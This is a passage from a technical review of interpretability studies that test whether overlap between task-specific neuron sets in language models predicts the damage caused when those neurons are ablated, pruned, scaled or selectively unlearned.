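Neuroscientists have linked language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning to different networks in the human brain. To find out whether language models have a similar division, Han and colleagues chose tasks from these four domains. Eight test language, such as subject-verb agreement. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition.

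Each example has an original and an altered version with different right answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The researchers scored neurons by attribution patching, a form of gradient attribution. They summed each neuron's scores over a task's examples and kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

To measure the effect of task A's neurons on task B, the researchers ran the model on B's original examples but replaced the activations of A's neurons with those from B's altered examples. If B depends on those neurons, the model should move towards the wrong answer.

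Tasks in the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9 per cent, and tasks in different domains had 3.0 per cent. Two tasks therefore shared about 23 per cent of each set within a domain and 6 per cent across domains. Both overlaps are far above the 0.05 per cent expected by chance. Ablating a task's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in its domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The difference appeared in all six models.

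| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop within domain (points) | Drop in other domains when this domain's neurons are ablated | Drop in this domain when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

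At this level, overlap predicts damage fairly well. Ranking the domains by how much they overlap with the others gives the same order as ranking them by how much ablating their neurons damages the others. The relationship is weaker within domains. Social tasks overlap with each other almost as much as language tasks do, but lose less than half as much accuracy. The social domain is also the only one where damage within the domain was not statistically significantly different from damage across domains.

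Formal reasoning strongly influences the overall averages. It accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations, and many of its tasks are closely related, such as adding numbers written as digits and adding numbers written as words. If all four domains counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

#### Averages and single pairs

Han and colleagues compared task overlap across models (average rank correlation 0.70) and damage across models (0.59), but neither the paper nor its supplement reports a correlation between overlap and damage across pairs of tasks.

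A difference between group averages is weaker evidence than an accurate prediction for each pair of tasks. Suppose addition shared 30 per cent of its neurons with multiplication and 5 per cent with sorting numbers, and ablating addition's neurons lowered the score on both tasks by 32 points. The difference in overlap would not correspond to any difference in damage, yet the domain averages could look exactly as they do in the table. Someone who knew only each task's domain could predict those averages without measuring any neurons.

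The averages also suggest that damage is not proportional to the number of shared neurons. Tasks in the same domain shared about four times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, but the damage was ten times as great. Either the shared neurons matter more within a domain, or neurons outside the overlap add to the damage.

#### Larger sets

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with cutoffs from 0.05 to 5 per cent. The overlaps in the next table are averages over the six models. The drops come only from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and apparently count the four domains equally.

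| Neurons kept | Chance overlap | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Drop within domain (points) | Drop across domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The clear separation between domains depends on keeping the neuron sets small. At 5 per cent, ablating a task's neurons lowers scores on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points, nearly as much as it lowers scores on tasks in the same domain at 0.1 per cent.

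The same overlap can also come with very different damage. An overlap of about 10 per cent comes with a drop of 29.0 points in one row and 16.6 in another, so a researcher can't predict the damage from the overlap without at least knowing the cutoff.

### Similar text or similar computation?

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, which alone might explain the overlap. As a first check, Han and colleagues computed the same scores for GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters that can do the language tasks but fails at nearly all the reasoning tasks. It often ranks the same answer higher for both versions of a problem.

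In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Most of GPT-2's difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and the remaining difference was barely significant. So the separation between kinds of reasoning seems to require a model that can do the reasoning. GPT-2's standardised effect size was 0.37, about half the lowest value among the large models, so the supplement overstates the gap when it calls GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker.

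In a second check, the researchers compared neuron overlap with text similarity between the prompts. They grouped the tasks automatically, first by neuron overlap and then by each of four measures of text similarity, and scored how well each grouping matched the four domains. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is what random grouping would give. Neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best text measure, which compares sentence embeddings (vectors that represent a sentence's meaning), scored 0.39.

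They also tested whether belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after controlling for text similarity. It did, but the coefficient was only 0.14 when they measured similarity with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three measures. Much of the link between domain and overlap may therefore reflect what the prompts are about.

Both checks concern overlap, not damage, so the study leaves open whether text similarity predicts damage between tasks as accurately as neuron overlap does. If it does, there would be little reason to compute the neuron sets.

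### Whole components and single neurons

Li and Subramani used only six tasks and smaller models, but they compared single neurons with whole components, meaning attention heads or entire feed-forward blocks. They scored both with gradient attribution, using integrated gradients and RelP.

A task's specificity gap is the accuracy it loses when its own units are ablated, minus the average it loses when other tasks' units are ablated. For neurons, the gap averaged 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. For components, it averaged 0.7 points with integrated gradients and 5.4 with RelP, so ablating another task's components reduced accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own.

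Different tasks also shared a larger proportion of their components than of their neurons. With integrated gradients, the component sets of two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. This is to be expected, because a feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons and almost any task will use some of them. The neuron sets overlapped by at most 0.19 in any model, except for those of ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. These two tasks are sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

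Li and Subramani describe specificity as correlated with overlap, but their evidence is this contrast between components and neurons. They don't report a correlation across pairs of tasks, and their neuron sets would be poorly suited to measuring one, because 14 of the 15 pairs have little overlap and the tasks in the remaining pair are nearly identical.

#### Damage without overlap

In one model, Gemma 2 2B, the set for addition contained 851 neurons and the other tasks' sets averaged about 2,440. Addition shared only 25 neurons with each of them on average, compared with about 9 expected by chance. Yet ablating the other tasks' neurons reduced accuracy on addition and the three multiple-choice tasks by an average of 26 to 31 per cent of its original level.

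The number of neurons removed explains little of this damage. The reported figures imply that removing random sets as large as each task's own reduced performance on the multiple-choice tasks by at most about 11 per cent. For the two ARC tasks, some of the damage presumably came from the neurons they share. Addition's neurons hardly appear in the other sets, so sharing doesn't explain the damage to addition, and a forecast based on overlap would have rated it as safe.

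#### The indirect-object task

In the task of finding a sentence's indirect object, known as IOI, the model reads text like "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to" and must answer "Frodo". Ablating the task's own neurons did not change the model's accuracy on IOI, so the task's specificity gap was not positive.

A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Li and Subramani ablated features instead of neurons. Features are units that a separately trained network extracts from the model's running state. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half the examples left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that identify the name vary between examples.

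If the same is true of neurons, another task's neurons could overlap heavily with the IOI set just because its prompts have a similar form. A task could also share no neurons with the IOI set and still depend on the neurons that select names.

#### Shared and exclusive parts

For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also distinguished the units both tasks use from the units only one uses, and ablated each group separately. They included only units that appeared in every example's set. Almost no neurons did, so they could run this test only on whole components.

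Ablating the shared components caused the largest drop on every task except addition, as one would predict from overlap. But ablating the components exclusive to one task generally harmed other tasks about as much as that task, or more. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95 per cent of its accuracy and 25 per cent of the other tasks'.

The test of the exclusive components is imperfect. "Exclusive" means that one partner task does not use them, but the reported damage is averaged over all five other tasks, some of which may use them.

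*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) used attribution scores to select the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for each of seven tasks, then dropped the neurons that appeared in all seven sets. In Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, suppressing a task's remaining neurons reduced accuracy only on that task. So in some models, most of the damage to other tasks may come from a core of neurons that every task depends on. Measuring the overlap between only two tasks can't separate this core from neurons that matter to those two tasks in particular.

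### Neurons shared by two, three or four tasks

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, separated shared from exclusive neurons directly. They studied two models that process images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The four tasks were answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption, and finding the caption that matches it. All four used the same images, so differences between tasks could not come from the images.

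Their score needs no backward pass, but it uses more information than activation-based saliency normally does. It measures how strongly a neuron's output pushes the model towards the right answer, and then how much this push weakens when the researchers disrupt the attention heads that matter most for the task. They kept the top 1 per cent of neurons for each task, grouped them by which tasks shared them, and masked one group at a time.

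The table gives the percentage drop in performance, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen. A negative number means performance improved, and a dash means the study reports no result.

| Tasks whose sets include the masked neurons | Questions | Reading | Captions | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 / 14.8 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 1.5 / 2.1 | 1.3 / 0.6 |
| Reading only | −0.5 / −3.4 | 6.5 / 9.2 | −0.4 / −0.9 | −0.6 / −0.3 |
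| Captions only | 0.5 / 2.4 | −2.0 / −3.8 | 6.2 / 7.4 | −0.2 / 0.1 |
| Matching only | 0.3 / 2.0 | −2.3 / −2.7 | −2.7 / −2.9 | 2.7 / 1.8 |
| Questions and reading | 1.3 / 3.9 | 9.8 / 12.5 | – | – |
| Questions and matching | 10.7 / 26.0 | – | – | 6.3 / 3.4 |
| Reading and captions | – | −1.2 / −2.3 | 0.9 / −1.3 | – |
| Questions, reading and captions | 1.4 / 4.8 | 3.1 / 3.8 | 14.3 / 16.1 | – |
| All four | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 3.9 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 1.2 / 1.0 |

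The first four rows are the best evidence that overlap predicts interference. Ablating neurons that were in only one task's set did little harm to the other three tasks. The largest drop was 2.4 per cent, and performance improved in 13 of 24 cases.

The effects of removing shared groups are harder to predict. In LLaVA, the neurons shared by question answering and matching were very important to both tasks. Those shared by reading and captions hardly mattered to either task, and in Qwen both tasks did better without them. Removing the neurons found in all four sets did only moderate damage. The groups differ in size, which makes the rows hard to compare, but removing random sets as large as the most harmful shared group never lowered performance by more than 2.3 per cent.

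The damage also depended on the test images. When Wang and colleagues covered up any writing in the pictures, the damage to LLaVA's captions from ablating the three-task group fell from 14.3 to 4.4 per cent, while the damage from ablating the neurons shared by questions and captions rose from 5.0 to 11.0 per cent. Both tests used the same neuron groups, so the overlaps were also the same.

### Measured asymmetry

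The same table shows that masking the neurons two tasks share can harm one task much more than the other. In LLaVA, masking the neurons shared by questions and reading lowered performance on reading by 9.8 per cent and on questions by only 1.3 per cent. In Qwen, masking those shared by questions and matching lowered performance on questions by 26.0 per cent and on matching by 3.4 per cent. Each task has its own performance measure, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but differences between the measures are unlikely to fully explain gaps this large.

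Some asymmetry also remains in Han and colleagues' averages over whole domains. Ablating social neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by 2.0 points, while ablating the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on social tasks by 3.7. Formal reasoning showed the reverse pattern: ablating its neurons lowered accuracy elsewhere by 3.0 points, while ablating the other domains' neurons lowered its accuracy by 1.9. Individual pairs of tasks are probably more asymmetric, since averaging over a domain hides much of the variation.

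In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) reported the most striking asymmetry, which is that amplifying arithmetic neurons harmed poetry but not the reverse. They selected neurons with an activation-based score that compares average activations on task text and on neutral text.

The evidence for this effect is thin. It comes from GPT-2, with one setting in each direction, and the paper reports no test of random neurons in the same early layer. The paper also contradicts itself, because its section on layers states that the arithmetic intervention has almost no effect on poetry.

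Their explanation that the arithmetic neurons come earlier in the model is plausible, but depth can't fully explain the result. In the large models, only language neurons were substantially present in the early layers, yet ablating them damaged other domains less than ablating any other group. Ablating an early neuron can harm a later computation only if that computation uses the neuron's output.

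### Other explanations for the damage

#### Fragile tasks

Some tasks may lose accuracy whichever neurons are ablated. If those tasks also have large overlaps, overlap will seem to predict damage even if the shared neurons are unimportant. Large neuron sets create a similar problem, because ablating them tends to do more damage across all tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, the set for picking out a colour had about 6,900 neurons, eight times as many as the set for addition.

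One way to deal with both is to subtract what is typical for each task. If D(A→B) is the drop on task B when A's neurons are ablated, then

adjusted drop = D(A→B) − average drop on B − average drop caused by A + overall average.

If overlap really identifies which tasks interfere, it should predict the adjusted drop. None of the studies reports such a test.

Ablating neurons from their own domain lowered performance on formal tasks by 32.0 points, while ablating neurons from other domains lowered it by 1.9, so formal tasks are not fragile in general. For social tasks, the drops were 7.9 and 3.7 points, so ablating other domains' neurons did nearly half as much damage as ablating their own.

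The opposite problem arises when a model's accuracy is already near chance before ablation. Gemma 2 2B scored 51 per cent on Boolean logic, which has two possible answers, so its accuracy could hardly fall further even if the ablation destroyed everything the model used for the task.

#### Shared answer formats

Two tasks can also share neurons because their answers have the same form. Seven of the nine physical tasks in the 46-task study use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third to complete, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The study scored neurons at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, where neurons that handle the format are likely to be active.

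The common template may account for some of the overlap among physical tasks, and it may be one reason the physical domain overlaps most with the others. Testing the same physical questions in several formats would separate the effect of the template from that of the physical content.

Li and Subramani altered their multiple-choice questions by reordering the answers, which changes the correct letter but not the knowledge needed to answer a science question. Their method therefore favours neurons that track the position of the correct answer, and an ARC set may contain few neurons that store scientific knowledge. However, the colour task uses the same format and kind of alteration, and its neurons overlapped little with those of the ARC tasks, so a shared format is evidently not enough to produce a large overlap.

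#### The replacement value

The damage from an ablation depends heavily on what replaces the activations. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, replacing them with their values on the altered input lowered accuracy by 18.3 points within domains and 2.0 across them, averaged equally over the four domains. The drops were 4.5 and 0.6 points when each neuron's mean was used instead, and 5.0 and about 0.7 with zero.

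Replacing activations with values from the altered input does more harm than setting them to zero, because those values push the model towards the wrong answer. The results for zeroing are more relevant to an engineer who plans to delete neurons, and they suggest that the expected damage is fairly small even for other tasks in the same domain, at least for sets of 0.1 per cent of neurons.

Replacement with altered values can also miss damage. A neuron that helps the model read "86 + 15" probably does much the same for "86 + 16", so replacing its value on one prompt with its value on the other changes almost nothing, even if arithmetic would fail without the neuron. The zero and mean replacements are therefore a useful check, particularly for language neurons. Scores in other domains fell by an average of 0.7 points when these neurons were set to zero and 0.6 when they were set to their mean,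 confirming that language neurons matter little to other domains.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that setting units to zero can cause harm unrelated to their importance. If a neuron's activation is normally far from zero, zeroing it gives later layers a value they rarely or never receive.

The effect of the replacement value varies by model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1 per cent of units for many grammatical patterns and compared replacing their activations with zero and with a mean activation. In five models whose mean activations were close to zero, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. With mean replacement, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by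 7.88 per cent, but ablating random units still lowered it by 5.82 per cent.

For Li and Subramani's neurons, the overall result was the same with zero ablation and mean ablation. Using the mean widened the specificity gap from 29.4 to 36.1 points with integrated gradients, and from 26.8 to 30.7 with RelP.

### Sets chosen by activation

The two main studies both use gradient attribution, and both compare an original input with an altered one, which excludes neurons that are equally active on both. An activation score computed on ordinary task text uses neither gradients nor a comparison, so it will also select neurons that are active on almost any text. Its sets should overlap more across domains, and the extra overlap may be only weakly related to damage. Activation-based sets may therefore not show the small overlaps and selective damage found in these studies.

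In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) ran a cross-task test using only activations. They tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for reasoning about other people's beliefs, they compared activations on 10 stories about false beliefs with those on 10 stories about outdated photographs. To find units for mathematics, they compared activations on hard sums with those on easy ones. They then set the top 1 per cent of units to zero.

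The results did not separate the two abilities. On all three tests of reasoning about beliefs, ablating the mathematics units did more damage than ablating the belief units. Ablating the top units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones on any test. On a mathematics test, ablating the least active units did the most damage.

This is a reason for caution about activation-based sets, but it does not directly test the neurons considered here, because Jamaa and colleagues ablated entries in the output of whole transformer layers, and each entry combines contributions from many neurons. They also used very few examples. Activation scores have done better at separating languages. The distribution-aware method found neurons whose ablation harmed mainly the target language.

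The vision-language study compared ways of scoring actual neurons. Masking the 1 per cent with the highest mean activation lowered performance by an average of 8.9 per cent in LLaVA and 12.0 per cent in Qwen. Masking random neurons lowered it by 1.2 and 2.0 per cent, and masking those chosen by Wang and colleagues' own score lowered it by 18.4 and 21.9 per cent. The averages for mean activation are approximate, because the paper gives identical figures for the two models on the reading task, which looks like a copying error. Still, an activation-based set of this size seems to contain many neurons that matter and many that don't. The study formed its shared groups using only Wang and colleagues' score, so it does not test whether overlap between activation-based sets predicts damage.

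The choice of comparison text can change the overlap. When Akhtar and colleagues compared positive and negative film reviews each with neutral text, 53 per cent of the selected neurons were the same for both. When they compared the two kinds of review directly with each other, the two sets of ten neurons did not overlap. Both comparisons used the same model, so ablating any given neuron would have done the same damage in either case.

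Activation scores can make overlap look like a better predictor of interference than it is. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, methods based on activation differences tend to select outlier neurons, whose activations are unusually large on all kinds of text. Two unrelated tasks may then share outliers, and setting these to zero may damage both. Overlap and damage would rise together only because the ablation had disrupted the whole model.

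## Edits that leave out the shared neurons

If shared neurons cause an edit's damage to other tasks, leaving them out of the edit should greatly reduce that damage. Researchers can test this by making the edit twice, once with the shared neurons and once without. This test is more direct than comparing overlap with damage across many pairs of tasks, because the model, the tasks and the scoring method stay the same. But leaving out the shared neurons also makes the edit smaller, and a smaller edit would probably do less damage whichever neurons it spared.

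### Mathematics without general language

Christ and colleagues ran this test on individual weights. Their method, MathNeuro, ranks weights by Wanda score, takes the top weights for mathematics, and drops any that are also among the top weights for general language. They used two general tests for the comparison, RACE (reading comprehension) and MMLU (general knowledge). They then set the remaining mathematics weights to zero in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating the process with five random calibration samples for each model.

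Pruning the full set of top mathematics weights destroyed every model's performance on both mathematics and the general tests. Pruning only the weights left after the subtraction still destroyed performance on mathematics, but it lowered scores on the general tests only about as much as pruning the same number of random weights did.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked best with the top 15 per cent of weights in each layer. Subtracting the top general-language weights from the top mathematics weights left only 1.5 per cent of the model with MMLU as the comparison and 1.8 per cent with RACE. More than four fifths of the top mathematics weights were therefore also top weights for general language. This large overlap correctly predicts that pruning all the top mathematics weights will harm general language. However, pruning only the small remainder was enough to remove mathematics, so the overlap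 did not mean that the two abilities were hard to separate.

The full set was more than five times the size of the remainder, so some of the extra damage may come from pruning more weights. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In the same model, pruning the full set destroyed mathematics at every cutoff down to 0.01 per cent, whereas pruning only the remainder did less damage to mathematics at low cutoffs, and the damage grew until about 5 per cent. At low cutoffs, the two sets differed only by a small number of shared weights, so mathematics must depend heavily on them. A stricter test would prune equal numbers of shared and unshared weights and compare the damage to general language.

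The subtraction might protect only the kinds of text used to choose the weights. To check, Christ and colleagues tested the pruned models on eight other tasks. Performance collapsed on all three mathematics tests and mostly held up on the other five, which covered common sense, dialogue and text prediction. The dialogue test is uninformative because the models' answers were apparently random with or without pruning.

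One example each of mathematics and general language was enough to find weights whose removal destroyed the model's mathematical ability. Removing them harmed performance on the general tests more than removing the weights found with 500 examples, but less than pruning the full set.

MathNeuro works on single weights, in both attention and feed-forward layers, so its results are weak evidence about tasks sharing whole neurons. Each neuron has thousands of weights, and two tasks can share a neuron while depending on different weights within it. Leaving whole neurons out of an edit might therefore work less well than leaving out single weights. The best cutoff ranged from 1 to 15 per cent across models, so anyone using the method on a new model would have to try several.

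#### Scaling instead of pruning

Christ and colleagues also strengthened the mathematics weights, multiplying them by 1.1 in the smaller models and 1.01 in the largest. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, a relative gain of 4 to 17 per cent. On MATH, a harder test, the best factors were smaller and the relative gains were 5 to 35 per cent. Scores on the general tests did not change.

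However, scaling random weights or the full, unsubtracted set also left the general scores steady. Scaling by these factors is evidently too gentle to show whether leaving out shared weights prevents damage. The gains may also be somewhat inflated, because the paper reports the best result from several cutoffs and factors. The GSM8K test had 200 questions, so a gain of 3 to 6 points is only 6 to 12 more correct answers.

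#### A repeat in four languages

*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (Shomali, Victor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, in English, German, French and Hindi. It removed quantitative subjects from MMLU so that the subtraction would not discard mathematics weights. Pruning was again selective in all three models. As the cutoff rose, mathematics scores fell sharply while general scores stayed comparatively stable.

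The gains from scaling mostly disappeared in the larger models. In English, scaling raised mathematics scores by up to 9.7 per cent of their original value in the 1-billion-parameter Llama, but changed them by only −1.4 to +2.4 per cent in the other two models. Shomali and colleagues suspect that their scaling factor of 1.01 was too small. They also found that most gains came from corrected arithmetic, and larger models make fewer arithmetic errors.

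In one case, pruning about 16,000 "mathematics" weights from Qwen3 4B substantially raised its English GSM8K score. The score barely rose under more lenient marking that accepted a number anywhere in the answer, so the model had mainly become better at following the expected format. A drop in accuracy after pruning could likewise reflect a change in answer format.

Shomali and colleagues also pruned random portions of the mathematics set. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed, and which weights were removed made little difference. This somewhat supports predicting damage from a simple count, since it suggests that interactions between weights do not dominate. But each portion contained many weights, so large differences between individual weights could have averaged out.

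Subtraction also changes the overlap that two sets would have by chance. Suppose every top list holds a fraction p of the weights and all the lists are independent. A weight is then in one list but not in another with probability p(1 − p), and the chance Jaccard overlap between two subtracted sets is

J ≈ p(1 − p) / (2 − p(1 − p)).

Shomali and colleagues use this as a baseline when comparing the mathematics weights of two languages, and find overlaps well above it except in the first and last few layers. At a 15 per cent cutoff, the formula gives 6.8 per cent. But real lists are far from independent. In Llama 3.2 1B, only about 2 per cent of the weights remained after the subtraction in English, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 1 per cent. The baseline is therefore too high, and the real overlaps are further above chance than they appear.

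### Ranking neurons by how specific they are

Selective pruning, which Pochinkov and Schoots introduced in 2024, removes whole neurons. It ranks them by how active they are on text the model should forget relative to text it should retain, and removes the most specialised first. Neurons that are equally active on both stay in the model until the more specialised ones are gone. As Pochinkov and Schoots pruned feed-forward neurons step by step, they measured how accurately the model predicted the next token in computer code, which it was meant to forget, and in general text.

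In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model tested, pruning that reduced accuracy on code by about 35 per cent also lowered accuracy on general text by 5 per cent. When the reduction on code reached about 80 per cent, the reduction on general text was 20 per cent. Perplexity on general text doubled when perplexity on code rose 64-fold. The method was therefore selective, but it became less so as pruning continued. The trade-off also changed fairly smoothly, which suggests that neurons range from mostly code to mostly general rather than falling into two clear groups. A task neuron set defined by a fixed cutoff does not show this range.

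These figures do not show how much the ratio itself helps. That would require a comparison with neurons ranked by their activity on code alone.

Pochinkov and Schoots found similar tasks harder to separate, as one would expect if such tasks share more neurons. They could remove code from general text more cleanly than they could remove Python from other programming languages. Tasks were also harder to separate in Pythia models than in OPT, Galactica or RoBERTa. The researchers had expected dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, to make separation harder by spreading each ability over more neurons, but Pythia was the only one of the four trained without it.

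The advantage of feed-forward neurons over units in attention layers also varied by model. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention units. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6 points.

### Neurons that every task shares

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that shared neurons cause interference. Its seven tasks are Chinese, American and Swiss legal questions, school mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. The study used gradient attribution to score units in the feed-forward and attention layers. It then ablated the top 0.5 per cent of units for each task, both including and excluding those common to all seven sets.

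| Model | Units in each task's set | Units in all seven sets | Shared part of each set | Effect on other tasks of ablating the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7% | Nearly all collapse |
| Qwen3 14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6% | Nearly all collapse |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6% | Nearly all collapse for five of the seven sets |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9% | Nearly all collapse, except for the mathematics set |
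| Gemma 3 12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0% | Small |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3% | Small |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% | Small |

In the first four models, leaving out the shared units greatly reduced the interference, so ablation lowered accuracy mainly on the task the units came from. Leaving them out could make little difference in the last three models, where ablating one task's full set already did little harm to the other tasks. GPT-OSS-20B had no shared units to leave out.

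The two Qwen models are particularly informative because leaving out the shared units hardly made the edit smaller. In Qwen3 8B, the full edit caused a collapse on nearly every task, while sparing 316 of the 5,529 units limited the damage to one task, and the size of the edit can't explain that difference. The units common to all seven sets may also be the most influential ones for each task, so a further control would be to spare the same number of unshared units with equally high scores.

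The number of shared units poorly predicts how much ablation harms other tasks. In Gemma 3 12B, 14 per cent of each set was common to all seven tasks, and ablating the full set did little harm to other tasks. In the Qwen models, less than 6 per cent was common, yet performance collapsed on nearly every task. So the damage must depend on what the shared units do in each model.

Overlap between pairs of tasks did not consistently predict interference. The three legal tasks shared relatively many units with one another in five models, and in the three models with little interference, ablating one legal task's units tended to harm the other two slightly. But in both Gemma models, the legal units also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical common sense, and ablating the legal units generally left performance on those tasks intact.

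Part of the collapse may come from answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the two-option test of physical common sense, yet ablated models often scored close to zero, probably because they had stopped giving answers that could be scored. Some models had this problem before any ablation. Gemma 4 E4B scored 0.76 per cent on the same test, and Qwen3 8B scored 14.2 per cent on the Swiss legal questions, which rose to 43.6 per cent after random units were ablated. The units shared by all seven tasks may therefore include many that the model needs to give any valid answer.

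The result also depends on the cutoff. The researchers chose 0.5 per cent because it separated the tasks most clearly. When they ablated the top 1 per cent, including the shared neurons, performance fell to nearly zero on every task.

### When sparing shared units does not help

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) trains a model further to make it forget part of its training data. The training raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to retain. In the feed-forward layers, it changes only units with high gradient attribution scores on the data to forget, while the attention layers can still change freely. These units are entries in the output of each feed-forward block, not single neurons.

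Restricting the training in this way generally helped the models keep other knowledge. On LUME, a test that mixes invented stories, fake personal details and real documents, Llama 2 7B answered 71 per cent of the retained questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent without the restriction. It forgot the targeted answers completely in both cases. The benefit was smaller in OLMo-1B, which scored 85.4 per cent with the restriction and 85.0 per cent without it. SIMU selected 1.4 per cent of the units in Llama for this test but 70 per cent in OLMo, leaving much less of OLMo protected.

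Agarwal and colleagues then asked whether the restriction should also exclude units that matter for the retained data. In OLMo-1B, less of the retained knowledge survived when they trained only the units specific to the forgotten data than when they also trained the shared units. They describe the difference as "not quite significant" and conclude only that excluding shared units aggressively may be suboptimal. The test covered one small model and one dataset, whose two parts contain very similar examples. The paper's counts of shared and unshared units are also inconsistent.

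The finding still makes sense because this kind of edit differs from ablation. Ablating a shared neuron removes its contribution to the retained task, but training it on both sets of data can also repair that contribution. Excluding shared neurons from the edit would prevent this repair, and may also force more of the forgetting into the attention layers, which are unprotected.

The number of trainable units probably does not explain the result. The same model generally retained more knowledge when a higher score threshold left fewer units trainable. If that trend had held here, the smaller set without the shared neurons should have done better.

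### Changing only part of a neuron's range

An edit may not need to spare a shared neuron if two concepts use different parts of its activation range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured the activations of units in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B on texts from different classes, such as sports and business news. The units were entries in the model's hidden state, selected for high activation. In GPT-2, the top 30 per cent of units for positive film reviews shared more than 60 per cent of their members with the top 30 per cent for negative reviews, compared with the 30 per cent expected by chance.

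For most units, the activations for one class followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and different classes often had different averages. The method, NeuronLens, sets a unit to zero only when its activation lies within

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on the class to remove. Suppose a unit averages 10 on sports and 14 on business, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The range for sports is 7.5 to 12.5, which covers nearly all sports texts but only about 7 per cent of business texts. If the business average were 12, the range would cover 69 per cent of them, and the method would offer little protection.

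The table compares this with setting the same units to zero on every text. It shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the class the researchers wanted to remove and the average drop for the other classes.

| Model and dataset | Target class, full ablation | Target class, range only | Other classes, full ablation | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
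| GPT-2, emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the range reduced the damage to other classes by up to 25 points while removing the target class almost as well. For encyclopedia topics in GPT-2, it reduced this damage by about 90 per cent. Both interventions used the same units, so any measure of overlap between the sets would be the same for both and could not predict the difference in damage.

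The remaining damage in Llama is large, at 48 to 66 points, partly because the method is applied to 30 per cent of the units in a layer, far more than a typical task neuron set contains. General abilities held up better. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to about 8 with range-based ablation and to about 12 with full ablation, and its MMLU score changed little under either.

#### Separation instead of overlap

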